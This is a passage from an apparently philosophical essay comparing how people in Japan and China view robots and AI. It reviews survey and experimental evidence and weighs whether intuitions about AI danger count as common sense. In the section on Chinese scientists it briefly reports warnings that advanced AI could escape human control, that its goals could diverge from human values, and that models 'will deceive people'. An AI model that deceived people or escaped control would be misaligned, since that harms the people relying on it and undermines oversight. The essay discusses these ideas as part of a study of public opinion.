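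Many people in Japan have seen the Western films too. *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023), a collection of essays about how different cultures picture intelligent machines, starts from the observation that Hollywood's stories dominate ideas about AI in the English-speaking West "and beyond". If such stories were enough on their own to produce the intuition that AI is dangerous, we would expect to find it in Japan as well as in the United States.

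Bartneck and colleagues say that stories in which robots take over the world are less common in Japan, where good robots often fight bad robots or human villains. They may well be right, and a few exceptions would not refute them, because their claim is about what is typical. But people who make this claim generally support it with famous examples. Testing it would require drawing a fair sample of stories from each country and counting how often the robots turn on people.

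### Asking people about robots

Since about 2005, psychologists have tested the last step of the account, that the Japanese find robots less threatening. Most have used the *Negative Attitude toward Robots Scale*, a questionnaire that Nomura, Suzuki and colleagues (2006) developed in Japan. Respondents rate 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements fall into three groups, about interacting with robots, their influence on society and robots with emotions. Researchers reverse the scores for positive statements, so a higher score means a more negative attitude.

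In the first comparison, *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (2005), Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues questioned only 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. The Japanese were significantly more negative than the others about robots' influence on society. Two years later, Bartneck and colleagues published answers from 467 people in seven countries, about half recruited at universities and the other half on internet forums for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

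| Country | Interaction | Influence on society | Emotions | From Aibo forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 | 63% |
| United Kingdom | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 50% |
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 | 60% |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 32% |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 | 38% |
| China | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 | 55% |
| Mexico | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 | 24% |

Other researchers often cite this study as proof that the Japanese are worried about robots. Bartneck and colleagues do conclude that the Japanese are concerned about robots' impact on society, but their figures hardly support this. On influence on society, the Japanese scored about the same as the Dutch and the British, and significantly less negatively than the Germans. Their score was the most negative only on emotions, and there it differed significantly only from the Germans' score. That result still doesn't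 fit the standard account well, because the statements about emotions include "If robots had emotions I would be able to make friends with them", and on that account readers of *Astro Boy* should be the most likely to agree.

How the researchers recruited participants may also have affected the countries' ranking. Aibo fans were more positive about robots than other participants, and they made up more than 60 per cent of the American sample but only a quarter of the Mexican one. The study is reasonable evidence that the Japanese are not exceptionally fond of robots, but weak evidence about which country likes them most.

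### Attitudes people may not report

MacDorman and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of people repeating popular opinions. They recruited 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. About half of the American participants were men, compared with 95 per cent of the Japanese, so the fairest comparison is between the men.

Japanese men had more experience of robots and reported warmer feelings towards them, but the differences were small. On a seven-point scale centred on zero, both groups preferred people to robots, the Japanese by 1.8 points and the Americans by 2.2. Two questions about danger gave conflicting results. The Americans rated robots as slightly unsafe while the Japanese were neutral, which fits the standard account. But when comparing robots with people, both groups said that people were more threatening, and the Americans said so more strongly.

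The participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words. In one round, a person might press one key for robots and weapons and another for humans and harmless objects. In the other, the pairs are swapped. Someone who associates robots with weapons should be faster when the two share a key. The score, called D, compares average response times in the two rounds, adjusting for how much the person's times vary. It runs from −2 to 2, with 0 meaning no difference, and researchers usually regard around 0.15 as slight and 0.35 as moderate.

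Both groups associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots, and to the same degree (D = 0.40). Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and this association was somewhat stronger among American men (0.23) than among Japanese men (0.15). That difference is statistically significant but too small to suggest that one group is comfortable with robots and the other fears them. The test does not measure beliefs. MacDorman and colleagues note that people can pick up an association from their culture without agreeing with it, so an American who has seen *The Terminator* may link robots with guns without expecting a real robot to shoot anyone.

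*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) later combined the same two methods, a questionnaire and a reaction-time test, in two experiments, each with about 80 people from the Netherlands and 80 from Japan. On the questionnaire, the Japanese were slightly more positive overall, but nationality explained only about 2 per cent of the variation, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance both times. It came from the statements about emotions in the first experiment and from those about interaction in the second. The reaction-time test found no significant difference between the countries in either experiment. Diana and colleagues recruited 389 Japanese participants, but only 162 gave complete answers, and they may have been more interested in robots than those who dropped out.

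Other comparisons have conflicting results. *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK* (Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn) found that British people felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people did. But a review of 50 studies, cited by Karpus and colleagues in the paper described below, suggests that people in Japan and South Korea see robots less positively than people in the United States, Australia and France, despite having more contact with them. If Japanese culture strongly affected how people feel about robots, these studies should at least agree on the direction of the effect.

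### Playing for money against a machine

The strongest evidence for a real difference is behavioral. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who were paid to play one of two economic games, with 604 people who had played the same games in an earlier American study. Each person played once, either with another human or with an AI. The researchers told those who played with the AI that its developers wanted it to reason much as humans do.

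In one game, the Trust game, the first player can either stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by not cooperating. Players received real money for their points.

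The Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI than with humans, while the Japanese cooperated with both about equally. Americans also felt bad about exploiting a human but not a machine, while the Japanese felt much the same about both. Before collecting the Japanese data, Karpus and colleagues had publicly registered a prediction that people in Japan would exploit the AI too, though perhaps less than Americans did, so they had not simply set out to confirm a stereotype.

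The equal rates in Japan are less certain than the gap in the United States. The researchers aimed for 100 people in each role with each kind of partner. When they compare two groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference can be as large as

1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. It is larger still for second players in the Trust game, who had a choice to make only if the first player trusted them. The Japanese may therefore treat machines a little worse than humans without the study having detected it. Still, *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that studies consistently find less cooperation with AI partners than with humans, and most earlier experiments took place in Western countries. If other researchers repeat the Japanese result, it will be a notable exception.

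However, the game tests whether people will take advantage of a machine when they have the chance, not whether they think a machine would take advantage of them. A person who would feel guilty about cheating an AI could still be afraid of one. The first player in the Trust game takes a risk by relying on the machine, but can lose at most 30 points, and nothing suggests that the AI is cleverer than a human.

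### Liking a companion and fearing a superior

The intuition that AI is dangerous is about agents much smarter than humans, and hardly anyone in these studies was thinking about such agents. Most of the studies used a questionnaire about whether people would be nervous standing in front of a robot or talking to one. A few of its statements come closer to the intuition, such as "I feel that in the future society will be dominated by robots". But someone could agree with that forecast and welcome the prospect.

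People's reasons for liking robots often depend on the robots being harmless. A Japanese friend of Gygi's found some small dancing robots more endearing than children or animals because they had no ego and asked nothing of anyone. Gygi also describes an Aibo that pushed its head through a paper screen. Its developers would have blamed a faulty sensor, but its owner saw a sign of the dog's mischievous personality. People can enjoy disobedience in a toy dog because they can pick it up and turn it off. People who intuit that AI is dangerous worry about the same trait in an agent much smarter than its owner.

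Kitano's version of the standard account similarly distinguishes the Japanese belief in spirits from the independent robot minds of Western science fiction, because a tool gets its spirit from its bond with its owner. Kitano also explains that *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, is about keeping harmony in relationships in which everyone knows their place. A robot that keeps its place fits easily into this picture, but an agent that no longer needs an owner does not, and Kitano gives no reason to think that the Japanese would feel comfortable with one.

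MacDorman and colleagues suggest that their participants rated people as more threatening than robots because they understood that robots are controllable and people are not. If so, both the Japanese and the American academics relied on an assumption that would fail if humans lost control of AI. Someone can be relaxed about robots for this reason and still have the intuition that AI is dangerous. People can also be fond of AI and want to control it, as Ge and colleagues found among their Chinese respondents.

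Astro Boy is the best case for a link between Japanese stories and intuitions about whether AI is dangerous. He is far stronger than any human, makes his own decisions and uses his powers to protect people. Children who grow up with him have a vivid example of a good, powerful machine, which could weaken the feeling that powerful machines must be dangerous, much as Russell's gorilla analogy strengthens it. But he is one robot with a kind teacher, and Tezuka also drew robots who turned on humanity, so a reader could as easily conclude that the danger depends on how people make and treat such machines.

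National polls do not suggest that the Japanese see AI as a friend either. In Ipsos' 2026 survey they were unusually calm about AI products but not especially excited, and in Deltapoll's 2023 survey they leaned towards seeing more risks than benefits. If decades of lovable robots had made people trust intelligent machines, we would expect more enthusiasm. They may be calm because they have no strong feelings about AI products, and people like that could still think of machines much smarter than humans as either dangerous or safe.

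## China and what lies behind its optimistic answers

Surveys of Japan give conflicting results, but most surveys of China find optimism about AI. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said they were excited about AI products, compared with 33 per cent of Americans. The simplest explanation is that they meant it, and that they are excited because new technology has come with rising living standards for most of their lives. Another is that the government promotes AI and censors bad news about it. Zilan Qian argues in *Boarding China's Last Bus* (2026) that much of what looks like enthusiasm is fear of being left behind. If Chinese respondents are hiding doubts, or are keen on AI mainly because they fear being left behind, China is a weaker example of a country at ease with AI.

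### Forty-five years of getting richer

A Chinese person who is 60 today has lived through one of the fastest economic transformations in history. Sheehan points out in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that GDP per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020. He suspects that officials and many ordinary people came to expect disruption to leave nearly everyone better off in the end.

Much of this change was technological. China had no high-speed railways in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of them by 2025. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) quotes the technology writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time. Wang's grandmother now shops online by phone, and delivery drones fly above her apartment. Bai Guo, a business professor in Shanghai, told the newspaper that people enjoy what AI can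 do for them now, while dangers such as unemployment still feel remote.

This explanation fits the general pattern of greater optimism in poorer countries, but it works less well for young people, who missed most of the boom. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, starts from the two groups' different economic outlooks and job prospects. Yet youth unemployment in China is around 17 per cent, and ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes a generation that studied hard for office jobs just as growth slowed and AI began to threaten them.

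Good experiences with trains and phones are also poor evidence about agents much smarter than humans, because trains and phones have no goals of their own. These experiences may still lead people to expect any new technology to turn out well, and people who expect that might find talk of extinction absurd.

### What the state promotes and what it removes

The Chinese government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI to reach more than 70 per cent of society by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Officials present technology as a matter of national survival as well as convenience. Schools teach that China missed the industrial revolution and so suffered a century of humiliation by foreign powers. The same lesson appears in a saying that Mao adapted from Stalin, "those who fall behind get beaten". The state news agency also publicises the optimism itself. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic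 view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which most Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and suggests that practical benefits, legal safeguards and familiarity with rapid change may explain this.

Censors remove some of the bad news about AI. The New York Times reports that crashes involving self-driving cars attracted wide attention online before censors took down posts about them. State media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) describes how the internet regulator banned popular accounts and deleted posts by people who recommended a frugal, unambitious life. Index on Censorship, a magazine about free expression, reports that censors now police "gloomy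 emotions" as well as dissent. Neither report is specifically about AI, but officials who want to reduce pessimism online have little reason to exempt pessimism about AI.

Censorship also makes it hard to learn how much opposition there has been. In 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers by introducing robotaxis. Semafor, a news site, reports that drivers then paralysed the robotaxi system by repeatedly hailing cars and cancelling the rides. Sheehan heard the same story but couldn't find a record of it, and can't tell whether it was a rumour or censors removed the evidence.

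But the state does not forbid worry about AI. The taxi company's complaint became a top trending topic, and several policy advisers told Sheehan that the episode made officials take job losses seriously. In May 2026 the state-run China Daily published *'Emotional education' to counter AI-driven job uncertainty* (Zhou, 2026), which reports that four in five better-off parents feared AI would affect their children's job prospects. According to The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights*, the government has reportedly warned employers not to cut jobs openly. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) finds state media still strikingly confident about AI and work, but reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments in October to "exercise prudence" when introducing AI in industries that employ many people.

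State messaging can affect a survey by changing what people believe or what they are willing to say. A respondent who has read only good news about AI may sincerely report being excited, while one who has doubts may keep them private. Promising respondents anonymity would help only when they are hiding doubts.

### The last bus

Qian's explanation begins with the reform of state-owned companies in the 1990s. More than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, an industrial district of Shenyang in the north-east, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. State employers had often provided housing, medical care, schooling and pensions, so these workers lost much more than their wages. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001.

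Because some people grew rich while others were ruined, many concluded that those who failed had been lazy or slow. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, in which people feel they must seize each new opportunity because there may never be another. Qian's essay in the magazine Asterisk lists several of these opportunities. Around 2000 it was English, which tens of thousands of people practised by shouting phrases together in stadiums. In the late 2010s it was coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their devices. Many rushed to install it despite repeated government warnings about its security.

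On this view, people may call AI "beneficial" the way they once called English beneficial, because they thought they could not do without it. They may also mean that it benefits the country and not themselves. One economist compared the 1998 reforms to major surgery that the patient would have died without, and a laid-off worker might agree and still have been ruined. Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, but argues that questions about whether people trust or accept AI can't show how much.

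Others have described the same fear. The investor and writer Rui Ma told Semafor that the Chinese suffer from a "Fear of Being Obsolete", and the analyst Poe Zhao called the rush for OpenClaw "closer to grassroots career panic". Sheehan also quotes Zhao, so these reports are not fully independent. The state-run Science and Technology Daily provides stronger support, because it had little reason to invent public anxiety. In an article Sheehan cites, it blamed the OpenClaw craze on the fear of being "left behind" and told online platforms to stop encouraging that fear.

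Surveys confirm that many Chinese people expect AI to take jobs. Qian cites figures of 95 per cent for willingness to accept AI and 49 per cent for the belief that it will replace jobs. If both come from the same respondents, at least 44 per cent must hold both views. In S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), 47 per cent of Chinese internet users and 45 per cent of American ones agreed that they were afraid AI "could someday eliminate my job", even though the two countries feel very differently about AI in general. In a business school's survey of about 11,800 Chinese professionals, cited in The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026), a much higher 85.5 per cent said they might face unemployment within three years because of AI. Part of the difference may be that saying something might happen commits a person to less than saying they are afraid of it.

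These figures show that fear and optimism coexist, but not that the fear causes the optimism. S&P Global found much more fear for jobs in South Korea (67 per cent) and India (68 per cent), so such fear can be widespread in countries without China's history of layoffs.

Age is a better test, because people who remember the layoffs should feel the lesson most strongly. In S&P Global's Chinese sample, 55 per cent of over-55s feared for their jobs, the highest share of any age group, compared with 35 per cent of Americans that age. This supports Qian and counts against the view that older people are relaxed because they have seen life improve the most. But ChinaTalk reports that in a survey of more than 3,000 internet users by Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, younger people were more anxious about their occupations. S&P Global questioned only 1,000 people in China, so its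 estimate for one age group is rough.

Comparing regions could also help test Qian's theory. If the layoffs taught people to fear missing out, people in the north-east, where the layoffs were concentrated, should now be more driven by that fear than people in the Pearl River Delta. But Qian says the mentality has since spread to every class and region. If so, finding no regional difference would not count against the theory, which makes it harder to test.

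Ipsos asked about nervousness separately, and only 40 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, compared with 64 per cent of Americans. This is the strongest evidence against a purely fearful reading, because if panic lay behind most of China's enthusiasm, more people should have admitted to being nervous. Qian could reply that people are nervous about a colleague mastering the products first, rather than about the products themselves. A saying by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has spread on Chinese social media: you will not lose your job to an AI, but to someone who uses AI. A person who fears this is afraid of other people, and can be intensely afraid without thinking that AI itself might overpower humanity.

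### Questions that would separate the explanations

The fear of being left behind depends on other people moving ahead, so a pollster could ask how people would feel if everyone had to stop at once: "Suppose all countries agreed that nobody would use AI more advanced than today's. Would you be relieved or disappointed?" Someone who queued for OpenClaw because all her colleagues had it should be relieved, unlike someone who likes what it does for her, who should be disappointed.

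The survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities came close to testing whether people support AI merely to keep up. Only about a third supported a six-month worldwide pause in developing new AI systems, even though it would not have left Chinese students behind. This suggests that most of them had other reasons for supporting AI. But students at China's top universities are also the most likely to keep up with AI, and a pause on new systems would not help an office worker who is struggling with the existing ones.

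Surveys could also ask separately whether AI will be good for the country and for the respondent. People whose optimism comes from their own experience should give similar answers to both questions. High hopes for China and low hopes for oneself would fit both Qian's account and a public that has absorbed the official message about national strength.

No single survey question can show whether a sincere belief came from experience or from propaganda. Comparing China with Taiwan gives a clue, since Taiwan also grew rich through technology but has a free press. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people in Taiwan had almost as much hope for AI's economic benefits as people in China, but were clearly more worried about its risks. High hopes evidently don't require Communist Party messaging, though that messaging might partly explain why people in China worry less. The two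 societies differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't settle the question.

### Self-censorship and list experiments

People living under an authoritarian government may fear that the authorities will see their survey answers. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's political opinions for this reason. Researchers can't detect it by asking people whether they are lying, but they can let people respond without revealing their own answer.

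A list experiment does this by dividing respondents at random into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Everybody reports only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. Because chance made the groups alike, any difference between their averages should come from the additional statement:

share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count with it − average count without it.

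If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 70 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell what a person who answered "two" thinks of that statement. Agreeing with all the statements or none does reveal a person's view, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject.

Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024; CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party), used this method in two online surveys in 2020, each of about 2,000 people. About 94 per cent supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, compared with between 65 and 70 per cent in the list experiment. On average, people overstated their support for the regime by 28.5 percentage points. The share kept from protesting by fear of repression was 8 per cent when people were asked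 directly and nearly 40 per cent in the list experiment. Carter and colleagues think even the lower figures for support may be too high, because some respondents may have distrusted an online survey however it was worded.

Other researchers have found less concealment. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, by Robinson and Tannenberg, reports gaps of 16 to 22 points on four questions about support for the regime. *Making the List*, by Nicholson and Huang (2022), reports a 2018 survey of 1,602 Chinese internet users in which the gap varied by subject. Respondents overstated their trust in local government by 5.3 points, their trust in the central government by 13.7, and their support for abolishing the limit on presidential terms by 22.6.

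Nicholson and Huang also found that fear was probably not the only cause. People who tend to adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other people did, so people may praise the government partly out of politeness. Politeness could also explain some of the enthusiasm for AI, which the Chinese authorities and large companies constantly praise.

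Similar concealment could not explain why Chinese respondents are more excited about AI than Americans. If the 83 per cent who said they were excited included as much exaggeration as Carter and colleagues found about politics, the true figure would still be about 55 per cent, well above the American 33. Concealment could explain the gap in nervousness, but only if being nervous about an AI product were about as sensitive as opposing Xi. Adding 28.5 points to the 40 per cent of Chinese respondents who said they were nervous would give about 69 per cent, slightly more than in the United States. Adding 13.7 points, as for trust in the central government, would give 54 per cent, and adding 5.3 would give 45.

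That seems unlikely. State newspapers discuss anxiety about AI, and nearly half of S&P Global's Chinese respondents said they feared for their jobs. For most questions about AI products, the five-point gap for local government is probably a better guide. Questions about whether the government can be trusted to control AI are riskier to answer, because answering them means judging the government.

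A list experiment could check this by adding "AI products make me nervous" to three harmless statements, but it would need a large sample. With 800 people in each group, and counts with a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error would be

1.96 × 0.8 × √(1/800 + 1/800) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 percentage points. A gap of five points would be lost in the noise.

### Xi Jinping on losing control

China's leaders have begun to speak publicly about losing control of AI. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech given in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) asked how humans should "get along with thinking machines" and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". He also said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

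The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo it compiled to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI. According to MIRI, Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". Its quotation joins the beginning of one sentence to the end of the next, leaving out Xi's statement that AI's development must be "for the positive, for good and for humanity" and that its governance must be precise and effective. The cut doesn't reverse his meaning, since taking measures against loss of control implies that it is possible. But it makes the warning more prominent than it was in the full speech, where Xi called AI a "rare, historic opportunity" and described it as a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

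Specialists disagree about what he meant. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. The New York Times had reported in March that Xi told party leaders not to let AI "spiral out of control", but Arcesati says his January remarks were about future technologies in general. She finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry that an AI's goals might conflict with human ones. "Controllable", a common word in Chinese AI policy, can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests another motive. As Chinese models approach the best American ones, China gains credibility abroad by showing it shares other countries' concerns.

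None of this requires an intuition that AI is dangerous. Xi did not mention machines smarter than humans, and he said that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity". A government that values control has reason to want control over AI whether it fears superintelligence, hackers or political dissent. The language also predates this speech. MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that humans must be able to press a stop button.

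People who advise the Chinese government now seem to worry more about job losses and misinformation than about catastrophe. Sheehan asked about a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks over the coming decade, including catastrophic risk. In early 2024 they placed job losses sixth. In early 2026, job losses and misinformation were almost tied for first, far ahead of everything else. Sheehan stresses that the answers of such a small group prove little.

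### Scientists who want to slow down

Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, comes much closer to the intuition that AI is dangerous. In an interview with a People's Daily commentator, published as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng says human-level AI would be a tool, while superintelligence would be more like a living thing. People might not understand its thoughts, which would make it harder to control. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. Zeng thinks that training on human feedback, a common way of giving AI human values, would probably not work on superintelligence, and concludes that it is "better to slow down a bit" and make safety the first priority. China Daily, a state newspaper, chose to print these views, though it notes that they are not necessarily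 its own.

Zeng has also signed two international statements about AI risk: the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. MIRI quotes a similar warning from the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who said in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. The memo is less convincing about a third scientist, Xue Lan, because MIRI says Xue has expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI but quotes Xue only on the fragmentation of international agreements.

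A signature doesn't show how someone came to accept a statement. Zeng argues that superintelligence is dangerous because, although it might be "super-altruistic", nobody can be sure that it won't be malevolent. He may still have sensed the danger intuitively first, since people often look for arguments to support what already seems obvious to them. In a 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, Zeng said that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants". Stuart Russell makes a similar comparison with gorillas.

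Zeng and Yao take part in an international debate about AI safety, so they may have encountered the idea there rather than in a specifically Chinese source. MIRI also chose people who share its concerns, whereas AI researchers in the interviews mentioned earlier described widespread scepticism in China about a runaway increase in machine intelligence. Zeng and Yao's views are evidence that people educated in China can find the danger credible, but weaker evidence that many people in China find it obvious.

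## Does common sense have to be shared by all cultures?

Zeng Yi warns that superintelligence could bring catastrophe, while most of the students surveyed at Tsinghua and Peking Universities deny that AI could threaten humanity. Opinion in other countries is no more uniform. This variation suggests an argument against both sides of the AI dispute:

1. A common-sense datum must be common to all cultures.
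2. Neither the danger intuition nor the dismissal intuition is common to all cultures.
3. So neither intuition is a common-sense datum.

The argument is valid, so if its premises are true, nobody can shift the burden of proof just by calling an intuition common sense. Part of the first premise is true by definition, since a common-sense datum has to be widely shared. But "widely" could mean everywhere, in most places, or among people who have thought about the question. It is also not obvious why a proposition should become less secure because people on another continent doubt it.

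### Reid's marks of a first principle

The classic account of what makes something common sense comes from Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Reid argued that all reasoning has to start somewhere, so people must accept some propositions, which he called first principles, without deriving them from others. His examples include that there is a material world, that every change has a cause, and that some conduct is right and some wrong. He described such judgements as "no sooner understood than they are believed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

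Nobody can settle a dispute about a first principle by deriving it from something more basic. But Reid's *Judgment* (2006), a modern English version of one of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), describes five considerations that can still support one:

- It stands on the same footing as other principles that the doubter accepts.
- Denying it leads to absurd consequences.
- People of all ages and nations, educated or not, agree on it.
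- It appears so early in life that neither teaching nor bad reasoning can have produced it.
- People could not manage their everyday lives without it.

Agreement across cultures is only one of Reid's five marks of common sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his principles are common sense "because, but not only because, they are common to humanity". Reid thought agreement could support a belief but not make it true. He compared it to a mathematician showing a new proof to a friend. If the friend finds no mistake, the mathematician rightly becomes more confident in the proof, and if the friend objects, the mathematician rechecks it.

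Reid also set two conditions for agreement to have authority. First, everyone must be competent to judge the question. He thought this was true of first principles but not of specialised matters, where most people follow a few experts. Second, the agreement must not have a better explanation. Reid wrote that it has great authority "unless we can show some prejudice, as universal as the consent is", that might have caused it.

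The condition about competence creates a problem for anyone who calls an AI intuition common sense. Stuart Russell's remark that it "doesn't take a genius" to see the danger implies that everyone can judge it, so it would matter if much of the world disagreed. If Russell said instead that people need to know something about AI before their judgement counts, disagreement abroad would matter less, but the judgement would start to look like expert opinion. LeCun faces the same choice about the dismissal intuition.

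Neither intuition appears early in life, and people can get by without either. Reid's example of an early belief is that the people around us are living, thinking beings. Children believe this before anyone could teach it to them, and nobody could hold a conversation without believing it. Hardly any child has a view about superhuman agents, and most adults have never needed one.

The intuition that AI is dangerous is easier to defend when the question is whether it is as justified as a belief people already hold. Russell makes this kind of appeal with his gorilla comparison, asking listeners to judge smarter machines as they already judge humans' power over the other apes. His critics deny that the two beliefs are equally justified.

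Reid also thought that opinions contrary to first principles are absurd as well as false, and that nature gave humans a sense of the ridiculous to expose them. This seems to favour the dismissal intuition. If he was right, LeCun's phrase "preposterously ridiculous" could be more than an insult. But Reid warned that people can misuse ridicule just as they misuse argument, and that it takes judgement to notice this. Someone who laughs at AI risk may have detected an absurdity, or may just find the idea unfamiliar.

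### Universal but false, local but true

For most of history, almost everyone believed that the Earth stands still. A few astronomers disagreed, including Aristarchus in Greece and Aryabhata in India, but hardly any belief about nature has been closer to universal. Because this belief is false, universal agreement can't be enough to make a belief true.

Reid knew this example, and his condition about general causes of error covers it, because nobody can feel the Earth move and so everyone had the same reason to think it was still. An intuition about AI that everyone shared could be wrong in a similar way. Until recently, machines did only what people set them to do, which could make people everywhere feel safer than they are. People everywhere have also grown up among humans who compete for power, which could make them expect rivalry from machines that would not compete.

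A belief can also be secure without being universal. The English philosopher John Locke describes a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in the Netherlands sometimes became so hard in cold weather that people walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king had believed the ambassador's other strange stories, but this one convinced him that the man was lying. It was common sense to the Dutch that canals could freeze, and they were right to be sure of it, although many people in tropical countries would have disagreed or had no opinion.

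G. E. Moore, after whom the Moorean shift is named, did not argue that common-sense beliefs are true because people agree on them. "A Defence of Common Sense" (1925) begins with a list of things he claims to know with certainty, such as that he has a body and that the Earth existed for many years before he was born. He adds that very many other people know similar things about themselves, but he allows that some common-sense beliefs may be false. Noah Lemos defends the same tradition in *Common Sense* (2004), arguing that people can know particular facts before they have any general theory of how they know them. On this approach, a theory has to fit such facts because people know them. Most people will usually agree about facts this plain, but their knowledge does not depend on that agreement.

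A common-sense datum therefore doesn't have to be shared by all cultures. In principle, someone could be entitled to treat the danger intuition as a datum even if other cultures did not share it, as the Dutch could with ice. But the Dutch could have invited the king to visit in winter and see ice for himself. Nobody can yet offer a doubter comparable experience of agents much smarter than humans, so without wide agreement a person would need some other reason to think they know what such agents would be like. That reason would probably have to be an argument whose premises other people could examine.

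### Why independent agreement counts for more

Agreement can be evidence for a belief even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for common sense. In *Consensus Gentium*, Kelly (2011) explains when agreement counts as evidence by examining the old "common consent" argument that widespread belief in God supports the claim that God exists.

Suppose ten people do a difficult calculation and all get 138. You would be justified in believing that the answer is 138 even if you didn't know what the calculation was. The best explanation of their agreement is that 138 is correct, because ten people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. But if you then learned that only one of them did the calculation and the rest copied, the copying would explain the agreement whether or not the answer was right, and the ten answers would be no stronger evidence than one.

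A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each culture has a 60 per cent chance of judging a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly. If n cultures judge independently and all agree, their agreement is

(0.6 / 0.4)ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ

times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong. For ten cultures, that is about 58 times. If nine of them took their view from the tenth, it is only 1.5 times.

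The model assumes that people's judgments are better than chance. Anyone can check this for arithmetic, but there is no record of how well people judge agents much smarter than humans. If people generally misjudge such agents, wide agreement on a belief about them would be evidence against it.

Kelly does not require everyone to agree. If eight or nine of the ten people had got 138, their answer would still probably be right. Broad agreement about AI would likewise still have value if a few countries dissented. He also warns against ignoring a large group because a smaller one is better informed. On the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, contestants could ask the studio audience or phone a friend chosen for his or her knowledge. The audience was generally the better choice, although its members answered without consulting one another.

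Kelly thinks the best objection to the argument about God is that believers did not reach their views independently, since most learned their religion from other people. A defender can reply that some relatively isolated peoples arrived at similar beliefs, and that many people keep their religion after having a chance to reflect on it.

Ideas about AI have spread from person to person too. Deltapoll showed people in nine countries a sentence about extinction that came from an American organisation. Hollywood films reach all nine, and Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao take part in the same international debate as Hinton and Bengio. Similar answers in Britain and South Korea may therefore come more from shared sources than from people reaching the same view independently. The same would be true if people in several countries had all got their dismissal of AI risk from LeCun.

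Better evidence would come from people who reached a similar judgement without hearing of the Western debate. One candidate is a medieval Japanese tale, written long before that debate, in which discarded tools take revenge on people. But it gives only slight support to the intuition that AI is dangerous, because the tools are resentful rather than cleverer than their owners.

### Whether people disagree about the same thing

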